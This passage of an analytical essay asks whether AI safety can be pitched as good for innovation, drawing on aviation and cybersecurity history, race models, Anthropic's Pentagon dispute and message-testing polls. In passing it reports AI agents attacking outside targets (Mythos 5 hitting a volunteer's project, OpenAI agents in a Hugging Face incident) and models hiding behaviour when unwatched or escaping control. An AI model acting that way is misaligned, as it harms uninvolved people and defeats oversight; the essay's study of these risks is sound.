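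This history supports the claim that safety can help an industry grow. It does not show that investors seeking returns would have made flying safe by themselves, since governments were involved almost from the start. Airlines also had unusually strong reasons to prevent crashes, because the people who died were mostly their own customers and staff, and newspapers reported the deaths. After a crash, investigators could examine the wreckage and fix the fault before the next flight. An AI system that escaped human control might leave no one able to fix it.

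In cybersecurity, growth often came before security. Microsoft had already put Windows on most of the world's personal computers by January 2002, when Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. Damaging worms had spread through the company's software the year before. Web encryption is a good example for Ralston, though, because Netscape built it into its browser in the mid-1990s so that people could send their card details to online shops.

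Many of the losses from poor security also fall on people who never chose the product. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, the credit-records company. Most of them were not its customers and could not have avoided the breach by shopping around, because lenders had supplied their data. The size of the cybersecurity industry is therefore only partly a sign of success, since the $300 billion a year includes money that pays for the consequences of selling insecure software as well as money that enables online trade.

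A faulty AI product can hurt the person who bought it, as in aviation, or someone else, as in cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for example, attacked the project of a volunteer who had not bought anything from Anthropic.

### When customers pay for safety

Customers will sometimes pay a lot for safety once they have seen the danger. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain CT scans. It had set up its scanners wrongly. Reporters found similar accidents elsewhere, and patients and doctors became warier of the machines.

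Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that after radiation accidents involving medical scanners, patents for controlling radiation rose by more than 100% relative to patents for other features of the same kinds of equipment. Companies not involved in the accidents also patented more of these features. Some were simple alerts, but manufacturers also revived an old method of building the image that allowed much lower doses, although it was slower and gave poorer pictures. Hospitals performed fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner.

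This is the best case for the instrumental pitch because it required no change in the law. Buyers wanted safer machines enough to accept worse performance, and companies responded. Galasso and Luo also reason that fear is most likely to raise innovation overall when existing products are far less safe than they could be. AI developers have a lot of room to make their products safer.

However, the accidents had already happened, the victims were patients, and a hospital could check a new scanner's dose before buying it. A company buying an AI agent can check whether it gets invoices right but cannot easily check how it behaves when nobody is watching, so the company will pay more readily for reliability than for alignment.

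Evidence that trust raises adoption may therefore concern only reliability, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool after an audit finds few errors. Abiri also notes that companies say good governance frameworks streamline their development. That may well be true for them, but the companies that adopt such frameworks are probably those with the most to gain from them.

Sales at start-ups that make safety tools would be a more direct test of whether customers will pay for safety. Besides companies working on location checks and insurance standards, Ralston's fund has backed one that defends small businesses against digital attacks and others that work on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data-centre security. He writes that AI safety companies "must" become profitable and lasting businesses, but he gives no sales figures for any of the companies in his fund. The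 investments show that investors expect customers to pay, but only revenue and renewed contracts would show that they were right.

The services in his list also tend to protect whoever pays for them. A small business that buys protection from hackers gets most of the benefit. It has much less reason to pay for research that would stop a future model from harming people unconnected to the business.

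### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic is the obvious example for an advocate to cite. It presents itself as the AI company that takes safety most seriously, and Fortune reports that its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. This growth shows that a company can talk constantly about the dangers of AI and still attract customers quickly. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the latest quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

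It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's safety work attracted its customers, because the company also sells some of the most capable models in the world. A customer who wanted the best programming assistant might have bought the same product as one who wanted the safest. To separate these motives, someone would have to watch buyers choose between models of similar ability and price but different safety records.

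Anthropic, meanwhile, asked the US government for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

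*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

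The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, which is a separate question from whether the model pursues its developer's goals. But it exposes a weakness in the claim that the armed forces will pay for alignment because they need predictable systems. A general may want a model that reliably follows his orders but not want to buy it from a company that can refuse some uses. Anthropic could afford to lose that customer, since its total revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, during the dispute. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have dropped its limits on use.

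### When outsiders get most of the benefit

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to count it. Suppose an AI company can adopt two safety measures, separately or together. One defends its agents against hijacking, which customers worry about. Few customers ask about the other, which looks for hidden behaviour that could one day cause a disaster. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

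| | Defence against hijacking | Search for hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | 10 | 10 |
| Extra earnings | 12 | 2 |
| Harm spared to outsiders | 50 | 500 |
| Company's net gain | +2 | −8 |
| Net gain for everyone | +52 | +492 |

The business case supports only the defence against hijacking, because the company would lose 8 on the search. Yet the search does more than nine times as much good. The totals include the company's extra earnings as a real gain to society. If the company took those sales from its competitors instead, the totals would be 40 and 490, and the argument would still hold.

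Liability could make the search worthwhile for the company even if most victims never sued. If the company expected to pay for just 2% of the harm to outsiders, the search would save it another 10, leaving it 2 ahead.

Liability works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the 500 stands for a 1% chance of causing 50,000 of harm, and the company has only 400 in assets. Even if the law made it pay for all the harm, it could lose no more than 400, so its expected loss is only 4. With the 2 in extra earnings, the search is worth 6 to the company, less than the 10 it costs. Rogers saw this bankruptcy problem among small device makers, but a big enough disaster would cause more harm than even the largest AI company could pay for.

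Compulsory insurance could help. If the law required the company to insure against the full 50,000, a fair premium for a 1% annual risk would be about 500 a year. An insurer that could confirm that the search had removed the risk would charge far less, so the company would spend 10 on the search to get the discount. But the insurer has to be able to estimate the risk, check the work and pay the claim. If it cannot estimate the risk, it may refuse to offer cover, much as the plastics suppliers stopped supplying implant makers. No insurer could pay a claim for human extinction, so a government would have to require the search directly to protect people against that risk, and complying would leave the company 8 worse off.

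## Does safety help a company or a country win a race?

A company or country that pays for safety work may fall behind competitors that skip it. Some advocates argue the opposite, that whoever has safe AI will lead. AE Studio, for example, tells American officials that a country with aligned AI will have AI "it can trust with the mission".

Leading in AI can mean using it well or being the first to build the most powerful AI. An army that can rely on its AI systems may well defeat one that can't, even if the other side's systems are slightly more capable. But that doesn't show that careful developers will be the first to build the most powerful AI.

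### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Every value is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
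3. Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

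Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

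s = µ / (e × n), or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

For two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, the table shows what happens as they cut their safety together, and whether one of them would gain by cutting a little more.

| Safety of both teams | Chance of disaster | Each team's chance of success | A team's chance of success if it alone cuts another 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 50% | 52.1% |
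| 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 41.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 30.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 24.7% |

Each cut in safety makes sense for the team that makes it, until both teams' safety levels reach 0.5. By then the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team is half as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Both would prefer to go back to complete safety, but a team that went back alone would usually lose.

The result depends heavily on the parameter values. If capability counts for twice as much (µ = 2), or if enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The chance of disaster also rises, to about 67%, if the two teams know their own capabilities or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to reduce safety.

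All these results depend on the assumptions that safety slows a team down, that only one team wins the prize, and that the teams judge the risk correctly. Advocates who argue that safety makes a company or country more competitive dispute the first assumption.

### If safety also improves performance

In *AI Arms Race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. It is easy to add this to the model. Suppose each unit of safety still costs one point of speed but adds b points of performance. A team's score is then c − (1 − b)s, and cutting safety gains it less. The teams now settle at

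s = µ / (e × n × (1 − b)), again with a maximum of 1.

In the two-team example, if safety work restores a quarter of the progress a team gives up for it (b = 0.25), the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33%. If it restores half, both teams choose complete safety. Safety work can therefore end the race to the bottom without restoring all the lost progress, though with five teams it would have to restore 80%. The safer team gets ahead, as advocates promise, only if safety work restores more progress than the team gave up (b > 1).

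This result supports the pitch, but it assumes that every precaution against disaster improves performance equally. Suppose instead that half of the precautions cause no overall slowdown, like a defence against hijacking whose benefits make up for the time it takes, while the other half slow a team as much as before, like a search for hidden behaviour. Both teams adopt the first half, which brings their safety to 0.5. They stopped at that level before, so neither has any reason to add the second half, and the chance of disaster is still 50%.

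In a fiercer race with five teams, the free precautions would raise safety from 0.2 to 0.5 and cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. Profitable safety work can therefore set a minimum that even reckless teams will meet, but it gives them no reason to do more.

### More competitors, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The reason, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

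In this model, giving each firm more money or computing power always speeds up development. It also makes development safer when there are few competitors, because the firms put some of it into safety, but riskier when there are many. An official who subsidises AI companies hoping to make them safer would therefore need to know how many firms are competing.

The three economists also found that a firm can benefit from committing to slower, safer development. If rivals believe the commitment, they feel less pressure and slow down too. This is a commercial argument for caution, but it differs from AE Studio's because the careful firm benefits from a safer race even if it doesn't win.

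Gan (2026) is less hopeful about what one company can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that limits the computing power each uses to make AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

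These figures illustrate how the race works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%. A slower pace helps in this model mainly by giving safety researchers more time to learn, so someone who expects them to learn little from the extra months should expect less benefit.

Gan also tested whether devoting more computing power to safety could replace a limit on speed. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the model's usual share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Six large technology companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, agreed to safety controls and audits on 29 September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce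 the risk but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two firms that can develop AI faster than researchers learn to make it safe. Better safety methods would make a race between the firms less dangerous, but they may still end up racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

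### Helping careful developers go faster

Governments could also try to change who is fastest. In a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a careful team moves one step per round, while a careless team moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If careless teams move 1.5 steps, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster they run:

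- Above about 78%, teams tend to choose safety without encouragement.
- Between about 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads because careless teams beat careful ones to the prize.
- Below about 33%, the teams as a group do better by being careless.

The researchers then let careful teams help each other, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. If two careful teams each give up 1.5 steps of their own speed to give the other 3, both move 2.5 steps per round, which is faster than a careless team. By their formula, such teams tend to prevail over careless ones when the risk is above about 44%, down from 78% without the help. The claim that safety makes a team more competitive then holds, because helping each other gives careful teams an advantage that safety alone did not.

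But a team does better still if it accepts help and gives none, so few teams offer rewards for long. A government could pay for the rewards instead, as Rosenblatt proposed with grants and computing credits. Han and colleagues found that when the risk was in the middle range, punishing careless teams by slowing them down was usually at least as effective as rewarding safe ones. Rewards worked better when the size of the risk was unknown, because strong punishment could also suppress fast development that was worth the risk.

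That last point comes from a model in which a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. If a disaster would also hurt outsiders, fast and careless development could do more harm than good even when the risk of disaster is low.

According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can make things worse. A government would therefore need a fairly accurate measure of how careful each developer is before it could safely subsidise the more careful ones.

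### The case for a careful leader

Many people in AI safety argue more modestly that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it is better for a careful developer to build it first, since a careless one would put everyone at risk. This argument does not assume that safety makes a developer faster.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.6. A team that is far ahead can therefore trade more of its lead for precautions than one with a rival close behind. Halving e has the same effect as doubling the lead, so a lead of 0.3 would also allow a safety level of 0.6.

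Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly to give itself time for safety. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him dismissing the alternative, an international treaty on safety, as "fanciful". If he is right that no treaty is possible, a careful leader may be the best outcome available.

Some experimental evidence suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward but raised their risk of a setback. Among 338 participants, those who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often. But this effect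 was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned to look for it. The winners had also made more unsafe choices on average than the losers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so developers who ignore safety may build it first. A careful developer would then need another advantage, such as better researchers or more computing power. It would also eventually have to use its lead to work on safety, even though a rival could use every month of delay to catch up.

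Anthropic's "race to the top" argument adds another reason to want a careful company near the front: rivals may copy its safety practices. This is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's claim that alignment is a national asset. If Chinese companies copied an American alignment method, the world would probably be safer, but the United States would lose whatever advantage the method had given it. An advocate who wants alignment to spread should welcome the copying, while an official who funded the method to beat China might try to keep it secret.

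Competition has also changed what Anthropic is willing to do. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself.

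That is a serious problem for the argument, because Coxon resigned over self-improving AI and Amodei gave it as one reason for slowing down. If Mowshowitz is right, the company that hoped to lead by being careful now thinks it must also do one of the riskiest things its rivals are doing.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay or decide against purchases, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every possible danger in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that many customers have left.

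### The danger of race language

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can be dangerous whether or not anyone is racing. Officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety. They may also treat foreign researchers as opponents, although their countries need to cooperate to avoid shared dangers. Han and colleagues similarly argue that people who believe in the race may feel obliged to neglect precautions "just to 'win'".

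If so, an advocate who tells a minister that safe AI will win the race may increase the danger she wants to reduce. In the model, this would raise enmity (e), the harm each team sees in a rival's success, and teams choose less safety when enmity is higher.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers indirect support. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, while the size of the risk and people's general attitude to risk predicted little. Someone who constantly hears that a rival is being reckless might react the same way. But the researchers did not compare race language with other language, so their results don't show whether a different description would have made people more careful.

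Defenders of race language can reply that the rivalry is real and that officials will think about it whatever advocates say. Some critics accept the rivalry but argue that racing is still a bad strategy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the belief that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a country's rivals have good reason to go to war before it gets superintelligence. They also argue that the race would increase the risks of losing control of the AI and of undermining democracy at home. They consider the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to hold back if each trusted the other to do the same.

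Abiri examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters promise faster innovation, a lasting lead and greater national security. Abiri disputes the lasting lead because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also disputes the security gains, arguing that looser rules would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone, including the country that loosened them.

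Abiri's point about security is stronger than his point about the lead. If AI begins to speed up its own development, even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. If capabilities spread within months, a country that slows down alone will soon lose its lead, which is what supporters of racing fear. His argument works best for rules that cause little delay or that both countries adopt.

### How the argument is received in 2026

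Investors have given companies strong reasons to hurry. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and would need to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. An investor in these companies may like safety work that protects a launch, but will not readily accept a delay that lets a competitor launch first.

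President Trump put the national version of the argument more bluntly that month, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeating that he would not slow AI down.

Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, called the claim that any slowdown would let China win "a self-serving con". Hyams is a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. He pointed out that many who make the claim have money in AI, and that the Trump administration had reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. He also argued that China is not close to catching up. Its companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of their progress comes from training on the output of American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did.

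Hyams thinks China is too far behind for the United States to need to race, while Abiri thinks China catches up too fast for racing to be worthwhile. Both could be right if Chinese companies stay close mainly by learning from American ones. But officials who hear the two arguments separately could easily conclude that critics of the race will use whichever facts suit them.

Others have tried to redefine winning. The economist Rogoff (2026), in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, wrote that victory would matter little if the race created dangers no country could contain. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, took up Trump's slogan and argued that success has to mean systems that stay under control, since a fast car is useless if nobody can steer it. Unlike the promise that safety will speed up development, this comparison allows for safety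 measures that slow it down.

Thorbecke also reports that Chinese companies have begun to take safety more seriously. In one analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. Tencent has since released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing the model in stages.

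These companies may be copying Western practice, as Anthropic would hope, but Thorbecke also sees growing pressure at home. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to its AI safety framework, and officials have announced plans for a broader AI law. The Communist Party has its own reason, unrelated to beating the United States, to worry about machines it can't control.

The changes weaken the claim that Chinese developers will ignore safety whatever Americans do. But they are recent, and a safety report does not show that a company would delay a dangerous model. Trump also said that he and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that their countries needed "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

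## Do such messages persuade anyone?

Advocates tell founders, investors and officials that safety helps innovation because they expect these people to ignore a plain warning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this expectation. To run one, researchers would need to give some of these people an innovation argument for AI safety, give others a different argument, and compare their support afterwards.

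Consultancies may hold private evidence. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a guide to winning arguments about AI in Britain, draws on data from members of parliament and technology professionals. But the published studies mostly cover other audiences, messages or causes.

### Machine-learning researchers

In 2022 two supporters of AI safety research ran a pilot study of introductory readings and talks. They contacted randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 28 took part. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

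Participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, ranked first. Two more philosophical pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, ranked last, although people already worried about AI often recommend them. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

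This seems to support the approach of *Concrete Problems*, which gave researchers well-defined technical tasks and left out extinction. But readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly argue that AI poses an existential risk. The ratings show whether researchers enjoyed and agreed with an article, not whether it changed their minds, so an article unrelated to AI risk could have won.

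However, a talk by Vael Gates, one of the two organisers, shared second place even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. Participants probably knew that Gates was involved, which may have affected their ratings. Still, the result suggests that technical people will listen to the alarming claim if the speaker presents it in a way they respect. The study didn't test an innovation argument, and the items differed in author and content as well as style.

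### Legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) is the closest thing to the missing experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the control messages only described the think tank. The messages also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. For example, one story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

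The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and registrations and attendance for a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control messages, and stories raised it by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, about 134 would have responded to a story.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators in both parties responded equally to emails about competition and emails about ethics. Advocates who assume that officials only open emails about beating China are therefore probably wrong. But the study measured clicks rather than votes, and the competition emails didn't argue that safety would help America compete. The study also predates ChatGPT, and few legislators had firm opinions about AI then.

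*Is technology governance changing* (2024) offers more support for economic arguments. It found that public discussion of AI influenced US policymakers' attention to the subject only when it covered the economic side. This finding concerns what policymakers notice rather than what they support. Many may already support some oversight, as a majority of American local policymakers did in surveys in 2022 and 2023.

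### Investors and founders

*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports the views of 56 venture capitalists surveyed between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, and over 90% saw major opportunities in products such as assurance systems and governance tools.

The organisations behind the survey promote this kind of investment, and investors who already liked the idea were probably more willing to answer. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 73% would be about 12 percentage points. "Responsible AI" can also mean privacy and product quality, so an investor could endorse it without thinking about loss of control.

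Investors' choices may differ from their survey answers. In one experiment, economists asked venture capitalists and start-up founders to rate profiles of possible partners. The participants knew that their ratings would help match them with real partners. Both groups showed less interest when a profile had a randomly added label for environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals, mainly because they expected such partners to be less profitable.

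Rosenblatt and Ralston are trying to overcome the same suspicion when they argue that safety pays. The experiment shows that investors can hold this suspicion, but it doesn't show that an argument removes it. AI safety might also fare better than ESG, because a buyer can see the point of an agent that resists hijacking. Or it might fare worse, because investors associate it with delay.

Two online experiments with American retail investors tested moral appeals. An appeal to fairness worked better when the ethical investment also looked lucrative than when ethics and profit conflicted. This gives some support to stating the moral and commercial reasons for AI safety together, though buying shares is a much smaller commitment than holding back a product.

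### Which messages the public prefers

Researchers have tested far more messages on the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people about AI risk (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

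Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and to how remote an AI takeover is from everyday experience.

The method makes people compare messages, so they can't call everything important. But it only ranks the messages and doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. One of the six themes would have come first even if none of the 18 messages had made people more willing to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain.

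With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message could also pull down a whole theme. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People picked the other mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might also have done somewhat better or worse if its messages had been worded differently.

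None of the 18 messages presented safety as good for innovation. The results are therefore evidence about whether advocates should open with extinction when they address the public, but not about how the innovation pitch would have ranked.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The group registered its plan in advance and measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. SafeToSay, a guide to messages about AI safety, summarises the main lesson as the difference between an issue people notice and one they act on. A message that worries people may therefore not move them to act.

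### When a real incident replaced a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reactions. The scripts began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed rules.

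In the first round, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", including among the conservatives.

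This suggests that the messenger had been part of the problem, which fits the hostile reception of Amodei's essay a few weeks later. It also suggests that advocates can make a catastrophic risk believable without disguising it as something else. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious gives no sample size and names no sponsor, so it's hard to know how reliable the result is.

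Participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. The rules included government testing, incident reports and a way for companies to switch off AI in a crisis. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures. Advocates might therefore gain more support by describing exactly what a law would do than by arguing about why it is needed.

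Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script arguing against the rules. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for their children. Advocates who repeat the industry's grandest promises to make safety attractive might meet the same disbelief, though this result doesn't show that the public would reject the claim that safety helps innovation.

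British voters seem to react similarly. *UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, tested five policy messages in a YouGov survey in December 2025. Messages that offered hope without saying who would deliver it scored well at first, but their scores fell sharply when people thought them over. The most persuasive messages named someone responsible, a consequence and a remedy. Even supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK mostly preferred an argument for reining in technology billionaires to a pro-business one.

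### Can praising AI reduce support for rules?

Many innovation pitches begin by praising AI, but Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that such praise can reduce support for regulation. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages also made people more optimistic and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

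These messages were about energy and the environment, and they did not say that safety rules would help secure the benefits. An advocate who makes that point too might avoid the effect. But a listener who remembers only the praise could come away less willing to support the law.

### When pollsters make people choose

In most polls about AI and innovation, pollsters tell people that safety may slow innovation, the opposite of the innovation pitch, and then ask whether they prefer safety or innovation. Large majorities of Americans still choose safety.

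Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that voters favored strict rules "even if it slows innovation" by three to one. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a larger majority in a 2025 Gallup poll, conducted with a group that studies national competitiveness. Later polls by Fox News (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) included similar questions.

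| Poll | People surveyed | Choice for safety | Choice for innovation or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation: 62% | Fewer rules, even if risk increases: 20% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, even if development slows: 80% | Develop as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
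| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public: 80% | Promote innovation: 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Review advanced models for serious risks: 69% | Help companies develop AI quickly: 19% |

The gap between 62% and 80% may have more to do with wording than with opinion. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds less demanding than making strict ones, and included data security, which people may value for reasons unrelated to AI. Fox News asked people to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, without naming a downside to either. None of the four polls offered both safety and innovation as an answer, although advocates who present safety as good for innovation promise both.

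The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of voters wanted to ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. When the other choice was compulsory safety measures, support for the same ban fell to 21%. Campaigners for and against a ban could therefore each quote this survey as proof that Americans agree with them.

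Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It was lowest on a question about testing for national security risks, which included a warning that testing might slow American AI development and give government too much influence over companies. It was highest when respondents chose between required safeguards and no regulation at all. The questions did not all describe the same policy, so some of the difference reflects the policies rather than the framing.

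In one survey question, respondents were told that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, then asked whether they agreed that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% agreed. Someone who doubted the risk but trusted Congress to look into it had no good answer. The institute says in a heading that every oversight measure it tested had at least 65% support among Republicans, but only 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards.

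ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises another pollster, Blue Rose Research, more harshly. Blue Rose emphasised that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. It also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF objects that this figure has no credible basis. If ITIF is right, the test measured how well a false claim persuades people, so the result is of very little use to an honest advocate.

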